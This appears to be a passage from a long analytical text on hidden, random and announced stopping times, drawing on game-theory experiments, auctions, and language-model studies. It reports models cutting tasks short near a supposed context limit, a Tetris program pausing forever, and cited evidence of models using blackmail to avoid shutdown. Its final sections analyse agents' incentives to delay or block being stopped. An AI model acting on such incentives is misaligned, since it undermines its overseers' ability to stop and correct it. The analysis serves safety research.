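The difference in experience helps reconcile the two results. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. They fitted a statistical model to the choices people made in round 1 of a match, then used it to estimate what would have happened in Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment if the participants had played more matches. With the payoffs in that experiment, the threshold is 1/3.

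| Continuation probability | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first match, a large change in the continuation probability raises cooperation by only about 14 points. By the fifteenth, it raises cooperation by 61. People seem to start with habits that have little to do with the continuation probability, then learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and cooperate when it probably won't. An experiment where everyone plays only once, like the one at Royal Holloway, mostly measures those initial habits.

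Dal Bó and Fréchette wrote or co-wrote 40% of the papers in their data set, and those papers supplied 67% of the choices. They report that the main results also hold in the data from other researchers. The pooled studies used many payoffs, instructions and groups of participants, so the effect of experience doesn't depend on one laboratory's procedures.

When players know which round is the last, they tend to cooperate less as they gain experience. In Dal Bó's single-round games with a known end, cooperation fell from 27% in the first match to 7% in the tenth, and in the four-round games it fell from 32% to 21%. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel reviewed such experiments and found the same tendency for all the payoffs and lengths they examined. Experienced players typically cooperate until some late round as long as their partner does, and the first defection comes earlier as they play more matches.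 Backward induction predicts defection whatever the payoffs and length, so it describes how people's play changes with experience better than how they first play. The change can be slow, and how much people cooperate at the start depends on the payoffs and the length.

This implies that an owner who can choose the ending may underestimate the advantage of a random end if the trial uses inexperienced players. Such players may cooperate for most of a game with a known end, as some of the Royal Holloway pairs did, but learn to defect earlier when they play again.

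### Uncertainty about the other player

Dal Bó and Fréchette also address the 18.8% figure. They find that people cooperate more where cooperation is an equilibrium, but cooperation becomes common only if it is still worthwhile when a player seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate.

The calculation used earlier for the die shows what this means. Suppose a player thinks the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. With Dal Bó's 75-point table and γ = 1/2, grim trigger is worth 150 points against grim trigger and 55 against permanent defection. Always defecting is worth 145 and 90. The player should therefore cooperate only if

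150p + 55(1 − p) ≥ 145p + 90(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 7/8. Few students can have been that sure of a stranger. At γ = 3/4 the required confidence drops to 35%, although the share of rounds with mutual cooperation rose only to 25.6%.

In the 1978 experiment, raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.895 lowers the required confidence from 50% to 6%. The estimated cooperation rate in match 15 was 50% at the lower probability and 81% at the higher one. An owner who wants two agents to cooperate should therefore set the chance of stopping well below the threshold.

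Players' beliefs about each other also depend on what they have just experienced. In matches with γ = 1/2, Dal Bó's students cooperated 15% of the time if they had just played a series of single-round games and 38% of the time if they had just played with γ = 3/4. That difference is larger than the average difference between γ = 1/2 and γ = 3/4 (27% against 38%).

Replacing the partner with a robot whose strategy the player knows removes these doubts. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots that followed grim trigger, and varied the continuation probability so that cooperating was the best plan in some matches but not in others. The player has much the same problem as the agent with the machine, so the best plan is either never to defect or to defect in round 1.

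People didn't follow this pattern and cooperated less as a match went on, even though the chance of stopping was constant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that some of them were trying to guess the last round and defect in it. No partner could have given them a reason to become suspicious, so retaliation may not fully explain the decline in other experiments with random endings. An agent can know that the chance of stopping is constant and still act as if the end were getting closer.

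Other experiments show that people cooperate less under a random ending when the threat of retaliation is weak. In work by Duffy and Ochs that Dal Bó cites, people with a continuation probability of 0.9 cooperated 55% of the time when they kept the same partner. With a new partner every round, they cooperated only 6% of the time, in line with the theory. Dal Bó also cites Aoyagi and Fréchette, who gave players a noisy signal in place of their partner's actual move and found that cooperation fell as the noise increased.

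The effect was modest in a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to pay for something that benefits everyone. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's 1994 experiment, members didn't know what contributing cost the others. People who met only once contributed 29% of the time, compared with 40% for people who played together for at least 20 rounds and then continued with probability 0.9 after each round. Retaliation is harder to use to sustain cooperation when costs are hidden, because a player who sees someone not contribute can't tell whether that person is cheating or has a high cost.

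### Random ends described to language models

Researchers have repeated these experiments with language models, which read a description of the game and choose a move. The closest copy of a human experiment is *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), which gave six models Dal Bó's instructions almost unchanged. The prompt described each model as a UCLA undergraduate, explained the exchange rate for points, and introduced the four-sided die. The models dated from October 2024 to February 2025. Four copies of each model played four matches under each rule in each session. The table gives their cooperation rates.

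| Model | Known, one round | Known, four rounds | Die, γ = 0 | Die, γ = 1/2 | Die, γ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 47% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 21% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% | 63% | 65% | 66% |

Across all six models, cooperation was 38% with the die at γ = 3/4 and 24% with a known end after four rounds. This pooled result resembles the human one, but the two Claude models account for the whole difference. The other four cooperated slightly less under the random end than under the matching known end.

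The results for γ = 0 cast doubt on the Claude results too. At γ = 0 a match always ends after one round, so it is the same game whether or not the instructions mention a die. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 38% of its choices when the prompt said the match would last one round, but in 100% when the prompt gave a zero chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models responded to wording about the future rather than to the actual odds.

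Raising γ from 1/2 to 3/4 barely changed the models' average (38.4% and 37.8%), while the students' rate rose from 27% to 38%. The student figures combine both of Dal Bó's payoff tables, but the models' prompt contained only the 65-point one. With that table alone, the students' rate rose from 17% to 36% as the continuation probability crossed the threshold of 0.54. The students and models therefore differed more in their response to γ than the published comparison suggests.

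The reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost always defected. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium, so this wasn't a mistake in itself. But at γ = 3/4 mutual cooperation was also an equilibrium, and it would have earned them nearly twice as much in total.

At least one model responded more clearly when the stop chances covered a wider range. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which models played each other and ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. Before every move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the stop chance, the history of the match and the goal of maximizing its total score. Betraying a cooperator scored 5 points, mutual cooperation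 3 and mutual defection 1, so cooperation is possible in equilibrium if the stop chance is at most one half.

| Model | Stop chance 10% | Stop chance 25% | Stop chance 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed once the stop chance was above the threshold, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when the game was very unlikely to continue, and its copies had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase. When the stop chance rose from 10% to 25%, cooperation also fell from 63% to 47% for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, but barely changed for GPT-3.5 Turbo (81% to 80%).

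The models also had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros used two other language models to classify about 3,200 of these explanations. When the chance of stopping was 75%, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in nearly all of its explanations. At 25%, it cooperated 63% of the time when it mentioned the length and 82% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that considering the end made Gemini less cooperative, but a model's written reason may not be what caused its move. GPT-4o mini sometimes cited the 75% chance of stopping but cooperated anyway to build trust.

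These rates call for some caution because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed along with the stop chance. By the end of the 75% tournament, two thirds of the players were copies of Gemini. Even so, a fall from 77% to 2% is much too large to be noise, and the defections began on the first move of a match, before a model had seen its opponent play.

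### Recalling the textbook

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed examples in the social sciences, and language models are trained on much of that discussion. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the ones Axelrod used. A model that recognizes the game can repeat the standard advice, to defect in a single round and cooperate when more rounds may follow, without working out whether the chance of stopping is low enough to sustain cooperation. This is especially likely when the prompt copies a published experiment almost word for word. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory is of little use against unfamiliar opponents in a match of random length. Their argument makes it unlikely that a model was reproducing a memorized sequence of moves, but it could still have been applying a memorized rule.

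Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tried to avoid this with a neutral prompt that described an interaction with "another agent" and called the options L and R, without mentioning cooperation, defection or prisoners. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 from 2025. The researchers asked each model fifty times what it would do in round 1, and fifty times after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They inferred each model's strategy from its answers.

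They then added one sentence giving a stop chance of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude and Llama didn't change their strategies as the stop chance rose. Gemini became less likely to cooperate in round 1 and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less forgiving after both players defected, and less likely to return to cooperation after exploiting the other player.

Pal and colleagues regard Claude's failure to adapt, even at a 50% stop chance, as a weakness. But the payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold is exactly 50%, and grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four stop chances. Llama used grim trigger each time, so it did not need to adapt. Claude's strategy was harder to defend because it retaliated for one round and then forgave, which meant an opponent could gain by exploiting it whenever there was any chance of stopping. Testing whether these models respond to the threshold would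 require a stop chance above it, as in the 75% tournament.

Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the odds of another round. In an open-ended game with no stated chance of stopping, the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" led Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to defect almost always. The instruction to think about fair outcomes made all five models cooperate and forgive. This is a problem for any conclusion about random endings, because the theory assumes an agent that tries to maximize its reward. A model told about points in a prompt may have some other aim, such as being agreeable. If it cooperates, the experimenter can't tell whether it did so because of the chance of another round.

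These experiments can still show how a model reacts when only the prompt's description of the ending changes, but not what a program would learn from training on games that really stopped at random. The one-legged robot that threw itself forward at the time limit learned to do so from thousands of actual endings, without a written description of the limit.

One controlled comparison by Pal and colleagues bears directly on the end-of-horizon incentive. The five models played one another for ten rounds in all 15 possible pairings, including against copies of themselves. When the prompt said there would be at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said there would be exactly ten, four of the models still cooperated in every round, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all of its games.

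GPT-5 acted like the agent that cares for the machine for nine steps and strips it at the tenth, but it no longer treated the last round differently when the end was hidden. None of the models reasoned back from the last round to stop cooperating earlier, which Pal and colleagues count as a failure to use backward induction. But against partners that cooperate to the end, waiting until round 10 to defect is the best plan. With the study's usual payoffs, GPT-5 would earn 32 points by doing this, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout, and its partner would earn 27. If two copies of GPT-5 played each other, each would earn 28, two fewer than if neither had known which round was the last.

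The other four models did not take those 2 extra points, much like the models mentioned earlier that kept cooperating in most of their final rounds. If a model doesn't respond to a known end, hiding the end can't improve its behavior. GPT-5, the newest of the five, was the only one to take the points, and OpenAI has since released more capable models. An older model's failure to take the points in the last round is therefore poor evidence that its successors will do the same.

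## Keeping the stopping time from the agent

GPT-5 defected in round 10 only when it knew that this round was the last, so an owner could conclude that there is no need to roll dice or publish odds, and that it is enough not to tell the agent when it will stop. The argument for this has three steps:

1. The agent can't tell which step is its last.
2. It therefore can't save a harmful act for that step.
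3. The end-of-horizon incentive therefore disappears.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent that can't save the act for its last step may do it earlier. When the stopping time is uniform from 1 to 10, for example, the agent strips the machine at step 9 without knowing whether it will get another step. The machine is safe only if, at every step, the agent expects to run long enough for care to be worth at least 3.

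Secrecy has to create that expectation and maintain it. The agent must get no clues about when the run will end, its own guess about the stopping time must be close to what the owner wants it to believe, and earlier runs must not teach it otherwise.

### Clues to the last step

Suppose the owner makes a secret draw before every step, with a 1/10 chance that the step will be the last. Before the last step, a technician comes to copy the records. An agent that has worked out what the visit means takes care of the machine until the technician appears, then strips it. It earns 12 on average, as much as when it knew there were ten steps. The agent only needs a way to recognize the last step when it comes, not advance notice of it.

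Most clues are less reliable than this. Let q be the probability, given the clue, that the current step is the last. If the agent takes care now, it earns 1 and keeps a machine that will be worth 10 to it if it continues. Care is therefore at least as good as stripping if

1 + (1 − q) · 10 ≥ 3,

so the agent leaves the machine alone as long as q is at most 80%. Raising the probability from 10% to 80% changes the odds from 1:9 to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, a clue can do this only if it is 36 times as common before the last step as before other steps.

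An owner who needs the technician can use this result by also sending the technician before some ordinary steps. One in 36 is enough. If the parts sell for 6, the agent strips the machine once q is above 50%, so the owner has to send the technician before one ordinary step in nine.

An agent may also find clues to its stopping time that its owner never considered, such as the date or the length of its own log. The amount of work left is probably the hardest clue to hide, because owners often retire an agent when its work is done.

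### Guessing without any odds

If the owner doesn't tell the agent when the run will end, the agent acts on its own guess. Suppose the run will last ten steps, but the agent believes it has a one-half chance of being stopped after each step. It then strips the machine at step 1. If it had known the run's length, it would have taken care of the machine for nine steps, so secrecy made the outcome worse. An agent wrongly convinced that the run will last six steps strips the machine at step 6.

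Agents might also guess that the run ends at a round number of steps. Suppose the agent thinks the run may end after exactly ten steps, and otherwise expects a stop chance of 1/10 at every step. Reaching step 10 makes it more confident in its guess, because it was certain to get that far if the guess was right and had only a 39% chance otherwise. Even so, it strips the machine at step 10 only if it was more than about 58% sure of the guess at the start. If the parts sell for 6, 24% is enough. A vague suspicion about when the run ends is therefore a problem only when the agent has a lot to gain.

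Publishing the odds gives the agent less to guess about, but people may guess anyway, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that some of their participants did.

### What earlier runs reveal

If every run has the same hidden length, an agent can discover it quickly. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the owner draws a new length for each run, with a 1/10 chance of stopping at each step, and gives a 1% chance that the owner drew one length and reuses it. The first run ends after step 10, which fits both explanations equally well. When the second run also ends after step 10, the odds of a single length rise by a factor of 26, because new draws produce a run of exactly ten steps only 3.9% of the time. After a third such run the agent is 87% sure of the single length, and in the fourth run it strips the machine at step 10.

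A program can learn this without remembering earlier runs, because training adjusts its policy based on how those runs ended, and the program can count the steps in the current run.

When each run has a newly drawn stopping time, the agent can learn only the distribution from past runs. If the chance of stopping is always 1/10, an agent that has seen a thousand runs knows roughly that, and it takes care of the machine. The owner can safely publish the odds, since only the individual draws have to stay secret. With a less suitable distribution, the agent learns when to strip the machine.

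People also use earlier endings to predict the next one. Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past* describes an experiment in which teams played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against three different teams in turn. Nobody told them how long a match would last or how likely another round was. Cooperation declined during a match and unraveled toward the end. The participants had apparently come to treat an open-ended game as a finite one, and videos of the team discussions support this interpretation.

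Experience also helped, because average cooperation rose from one match to the next as the teams made a fresh start with each new opponent. But they didn't make a fresh start when the third match went on longer than they expected.

In Normann and Wallace's experiment, by contrast, cooperation didn't fall near the end among pairs who knew only the minimum number of rounds. But those pairs played only one match, so they had no earlier ending to learn from. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the use of teams, but together they suggest that hiding the end works best the first time people play.

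### Random closing in auctions

Auctioneers have used uncertain endings for centuries. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, mention a sale of two ships in November 1660, recorded in Samuel Pepys's diary, at which people could bid until a candle went out. (The candle kept the secret imperfectly, because bidders could see how much wax was left.)

A random closing time is meant to discourage last-minute bidding in auctions. In 2002, Roth and Ockenfels reported that most bidding on eBay, which closed its auctions at a fixed time, came in the last few minutes. They found no such rush of late bids on Amazon, which extended an auction after a late bid. A bid in the last second leaves rivals no time to respond, much as defecting in the last round of a repeated game leaves a partner no chance to retaliate.

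Füllbrunn and Sadrieh compared three closing rules in an experiment with 216 participants, almost all of them economics and management students in Magdeburg. In each auction, three participants bid for an item. It was worth a different amount to each of them, between 100 and 200 points, and each knew only their own value. They could raise their bids at every stage. When the auction closed, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids determined whether they won but not what they paid, so in any stage that might be the last, their best bid was the item's full value to them. In a stage that couldn't be the last, they could safely bid less.

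In the candle version, the chance that the auction would close was 5% after the first stage and rose by 5 percentage points with each stage, reaching 100% after the twentieth. The table shows when experienced bidders started to bid seriously.

| Closing rule | Possible last stages | Mean number of stages | Stage at which the median bid reached about full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
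| Coin toss after stage 5 | 5 or 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Candle | 1 to 20 | 5.29 | 1 |

In stage 5, the median bid under the fixed close was still below 40% of the item's value. About three quarters of experienced bidders placed their final bid in that stage under the coin toss, compared with less than a tenth under the fixed close. Not everybody followed the theory exactly, and in the candle auction only about a third of experienced bidding did. But bids clearly depended on whether the current stage could be the last.

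A random close makes waiting risky, so bidders in the candle auction made their serious bids sooner, which is what a seller wants. Even a 5% chance of closing after the first stage was enough, because bidders lost nothing by bidding early. But in the machine example, the agent is waiting to strip the machine, and if waiting becomes too risky, the agent will strip it sooner. So the auction experiment supports the claim that agents stop saving acts for the end, but it doesn't show that they give up those acts.

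The change in bidding had no measurable effect on the seller's revenue, the bidders' profits or the share of auctions won by the person who valued the item most. That share rose to almost 90% under all three rules. In the published version, Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2012) recommend the candle auction as equally efficient and much faster. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* reports that sellers did better with a candle auction when the item had the same value for every bidder.

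A candle auction can also close before the most interested bidder has arrived. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh couldn't measure this effect because all their participants were present from the start. They suggest announcing such auctions early or combining them with another format.

### Random closing on stock exchanges

Many stock exchanges set the day's closing price in an auction. They collect orders for several minutes and then execute them together at a single price. A large order in the last second can move this price before anyone can respond. In March 2009, one trade in the final seconds of Hong Kong's closing auction sent HSBC shares down 12.47% for the ten-minute session, according to the South China Morning Post's *Local brokers firm against return of HKEx closing auctions*. The exchange suspended the auctions that month.

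When Hong Kong brought back closing auctions in July 2016, it added a random close. The South China Morning Post's *Five things to know about Hong Kong stock market's new closing auction* explains that the auction now ends at a random moment between 4:08 and 4:10 pm. If every moment in those two minutes is equally likely, a trader who waits until the last ten seconds misses the auction 11 times out of 12. During those two minutes, traders can enter new orders but can't cancel or change old ones, so they can't place a misleading order and withdraw it at the end.

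Other exchanges use a similar rule. Markets Media compared Hong Kong's new auction with those in London and Australia. *Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation* (2020) describes Euronext's closing auction, which ends at a random time between 5:35:00 and 5:35:30 pm. Traders know the end to within thirty seconds, so the uncertainty affects only those who want to act at the last moment.

In theory, a little uncertainty about the stopping time can be enough. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) models a trader who can move the price most by joining an auction at the last moment, step 10. If there is an 8% chance that the auction closes after step 9 instead, the trader joins earlier and the market works better. Here too, the random end changes when the trader acts but doesn't keep the trader out. In the model, nobody else behaves strategically.

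*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) finds that after three stock markets introduced random endings for their opening and closing auctions, sudden price dislocations at the end of an auction became less likely and prices became less volatile. *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations* finds that Hong Kong's 2016 auction reduced manipulation more than an earlier auction that the exchange had suspended. But besides the random close, the exchange had introduced a limit on price movements, published more market data and changed the types of order it accepted, so the random close may explain only part of the reduction.

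### Language models that think they are running out of room

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. A coding agent that has filled its window can't simply continue, so the window gives it a kind of horizon even if nobody mentions an end.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Anthropic's model behaved near this limit when it ran Cognition's coding agent, Devin. As the window filled up, the model summarized its progress and became more decisive about finishing. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the limit, even if it had plenty of room. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

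Cognition first put reminders at the start of the prompt, but these weren't enough, and the developers had to add more at the end. They then found it simpler to switch on a version of the model with a one-million-token context window but never let it use more than 200,000 tokens. The model had filled only a fifth of the window when Cognition cut it off, and it no longer took the shortcuts.

This is a practical example of a hidden end. The model underestimated how much room it had left and acted on the end it expected, not the real one. Its shortcuts weren't necessarily an attempt to exploit the end, since an agent with little time left has good reason to choose quick jobs over slow ones. The office robot, for example, fetches the mail instead of the coffee when it has two steps left.

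The account is also a developer's report on a single model, and it gives no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred or how much the larger window reduced them. It supports the claim that a false belief about the end can spoil work well before the end, but it provides little evidence on whether hiding the end would remove a real end-of-horizon incentive.

### Interruptions without warning

If the stopping time is hidden from the agent, the end will also interrupt its work. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, cope with interruption. They gave mathematics and programming problems to several openly available models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then cut the reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of its full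 length and had the model continue from there. In some trials they closed the reasoning and demanded an answer, and in others they inserted an instruction to answer faster.

When the models had to answer after a cut, later cuts generally gave better accuracy, so the models could usually make some use of unfinished reasoning. But on difficult problems, early cuts led to answers up to ten times as long as usual, because the models kept reasoning in the answer. In programming tasks, they sometimes did so in code comments. A developer who wants to save time therefore has to limit the answer as well as the reasoning.

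The instruction to answer faster did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes ended their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic and define it as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining token limit. Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of cases on competition mathematics problems interrupted after 30% of the reasoning. The figure rose to 13.1% with a prompting method that makes the model reason more briefly.

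Like Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its supposed window, these models stopped working with plenty of room left, so a vague message that time is short can evidently hurt performance. But the message included no deadline, so the experiment doesn't show how useful an accurate warning would have been. The models also had nothing to gain from a harmful last act, and each task was a single question, whereas a coding agent may work for hours.

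### Training with random reasoning budgets

Developers can train a model to expect such interruptions. The usual training for reasoning models rewards only the answer they give after a complete chain of reasoning, within a fixed limit. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, instead train a model for several possible limits, without telling it which one will apply. If the limit is b(j) with probability P(j), the training maximizes

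sum over j of P(j) · (expected score of an answer after at most b(j) tokens of reasoning).

Only the answer at the stop is rewarded, so this resembles an experiment that pays participants for the last round. The researchers can let the model write up to 8,000 tokens, ask it for answers based on the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and weight each score by the probability of stopping at that point. This gives the same average as drawing a random limit for each problem, with less noise. The training method can also use the scores to identify which stretch of reasoning led to the correct answer.

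The researchers started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on 40,315 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The baseline is GRPO, a standard training method.

| Training | Average over 32 limits up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reasoning trained for 8,000 tokens only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
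| New method, longer limits more likely | 45.6% | 52.6% |
| New method, all four limits equally likely | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Training the reasoning for four equally likely limits, rather than only for the full 8,000 tokens, raised the average score by 1.1 percentage points but lowered the score at the full limit by 0.2 points. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from other parts of the method. One of those parts also varied the limit, since every version of the new method learned to write answers from reasoning cut off at all four lengths.

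The uncertain limit rewards a model for reaching a correct answer early, since that answer then counts at every later limit. As in the candle auction, the training makes something the designer wants happen sooner. The model also loses less from a sudden stop because it is more likely to have a usable answer ready.

### Finishing and handing over

Keeping work ready to hand over at all times can take effort away from the work itself. Suppose an agent produces one unit of work per step, but its successor can use only what the agent has written up. Writing up takes one step, however much there is to write. An agent that knows it has ten steps works for nine and writes everything up in the tenth, so its successor gets nine units.

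Now let the agent face a stop chance of 1/10 after each step, which also gives it ten steps on average. Its successor loses anything that the agent hasn't written up when it stops. If the agent writes up after every k steps of work, it completes the first write-up with probability γ^k and each later one with probability γ^(k+1), given the one before. The successor therefore gets on average

k · γ^k / (1 − γ^(k+1))

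units, where γ is 0.9. The best choice is k = 4, which gives 6.4 units. The uncertainty has cost the successor 2.6 of the original 9. The relative loss is smaller in longer runs. With a stop chance of 1/100, the successor can get about 87 units, compared with 99 if the agent knows that it has a hundred steps.

An owner has to weigh this loss against what the agent might do if it knew when it would be stopped. If the agent would use its last step to write up the work, the owner should tell it when that step comes. But if the agent would use that step to strip the machine, secrecy may be worth the loss.

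Advance notice doesn't guarantee a good handover either. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for later use without being asked, especially near the end of its context window, and Cognition considered relying on them. But the notes left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition used them in place of its own system for summarizing the work. Sometimes the model used more tokens for summaries than for solving the problem. Owners who organize the handover themselves lose less by keeping the stopping time secret.

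The machine's owner could also announce the end but first remove the means of exploiting it, as Hong Kong does when it stops traders from canceling orders before the random close. The owner could cut off the agent's access to tools it might misuse, then tell it to write up its work. This requires the owner to know which acts are dangerous, whereas a random end also deters acts that nobody has thought of, as long as the agent doesn't have too much to gain from them.

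### Misreporting the end

Cognition did give its model a window of a million tokens, but the model could wrongly expect to use all of it. An owner could go further by telling the agent it has fifty steps and retiring it after ten. If the agent believes the owner, it plans to strip the machine at step 50 and is retired before it can. The lie works whatever the price of the parts, whereas a random end works only if the agent runs for long enough on average. But the lie also keeps the agent from handing over its work, because at step 10 it thinks it has forty steps left to do so.

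The lie can survive a good deal of suspicion. Suppose the agent reaches step 10 and gives probability p to the owner's claim, with the remaining probability on this being the last step. If the claim is true, the agent can earn 40 from further care and 3 from the parts at step 50, or 43 in total. If the claim is false, care earns 1. Waiting is therefore better than stripping if

43p + (1 − p) > 3,

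so p only has to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. At a price of 30, the agent has to give the claim a probability of more than 42%.

The agent may stop believing the lie if the owner repeats it. If runs always stop after ten steps, the agent can learn the true length by remembering earlier runs or through training. Somebody may also publish the method. Cognition has described its solution on a public website, and later models could learn about it if their training data include the page.

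An agent that has discovered the lie may also disbelieve a true announcement. Suppose the owner later has fifty steps of work and says so. If the agent thinks the announcement has less than a 5% chance of being true and expects to be retired after ten steps as before, it strips the machine at step 10, and the owner loses the use of it for the other forty. A random end with published odds avoids this problem because the owner never has to say anything false. Traders in Hong Kong know that the auction will close at a random moment between 4:08 and 4:10, and they can learn only the distribution of closing times from earlier days.

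## Agents that can influence when they are stopped

Random stopping times, secrecy and false announcements all control what the agent knows about when it will be stopped. They assume that the agent does not influence when it is stopped, but some agents can. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) cites growing evidence that language models may use blackmail to avoid being shut down.

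The equivalence between stopping and discounting fails when the agent can influence when it is stopped, because the proof assumes that the agent can't change the chance of being stopped. That chance is a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to change, whereas a discount factor is part of what the agent wants.

### What a delay is worth

If the chance of stopping at each step is 0.1, taking care of the machine at every step earns 10 units of reward on average. Suppose the agent could cut that chance to 0.05, perhaps by persuading the owner to use a die with more sides. Care would then earn 20, so the agent would give up as much as 10 units of reward for the change. An agent that discounts at 0.9 and is never stopped also values care at 10, but it gains nothing from persuading the owner.

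| Agent | Value of care before | Value of care after | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, stop chance cut from 0.1 to 0.05 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Discount factor 0.9, no stop | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Discount factor 0.9, stop chance cut from 0.1 to 0.05 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 1.6 |

For the third agent, each step is worth 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 times as much as the one before, so care is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3. After the cut it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.95), or 6.9. The gain is small because most of the extra steps come late, and this agent gives little weight to late steps.

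However, discounting doesn't make an agent accept being stopped. If the owner unexpectedly came to retire the second agent, the agent would lose a future it values at 9 (the value of 10 from the next step on, discounted once).

A known end also gives the agent a reason to seek delay, since moving the end from step 10 to step 20 raises its total from 12 to 22. A random end can't remove this incentive, and the condition that protects the machine guarantees that it is large. The agent leaves the machine alone only if its future, 1/h, is worth more than the parts, and it loses that same future if the owner retires it when the die comes up six. If the parts sell for 100 and the owner has set the stop chance low enough to protect the machine, the agent would give up more than 100 to block the stop.

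Some ways of delaying a stop are welcome, such as working well when the owner retires agents that do poor work. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, observes that avoiding an early shutdown counts as resisting it if the agent manipulates the user, but not if it satisfies the user. This makes it hard to train an agent simply not to resist, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want.

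### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the owner adds a constant c to the reward at every step until the stop, including steps after the agent has stripped the machine. If the agent can't influence the stop, this adds c times the mean run length to every plan's expected total, so the best plan stays the same.

Now let the agent call for its own stop at any time. The table shows its expected total at a stop chance of 0.1.

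| Constant added | Care at every step | Strip at once, then carry on | Strip at once and call for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 100 | 93 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.8 | 2 | −5 | 2.2 |
| −2 | −10 | −17 | 1 |

In every row, careful work earns 7 more than stripping the machine and carrying on. But the last column changes by only the constant c, because that run lasts one step. When c is −2, the agent strips the machine and calls for a stop. It does the same at −0.8, even though careful work still earns it 0.2 a step. An agent that can choose its stopping time knows which step is its last, so the owner's die no longer matters and the original incentive returns in full.

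A positive constant has the opposite effect. If the designer adds 9 to every reward, the careful agent gains 100 instead of 10 by halving the stop chance. A designer who adds a bonus to every step for an unrelated reason may therefore give the agent a much stronger incentive to keep running.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. When AIXI predicts its next observation, its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. They prove that an agent that maximizes value acts as if death led to a state with zero reward forever. The designer doesn't set this zero, so it stays the same when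 the designer changes the other rewards.

Two of their theorems cover a version of the agent that knows how its environment works. If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, and at least one available action has some value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

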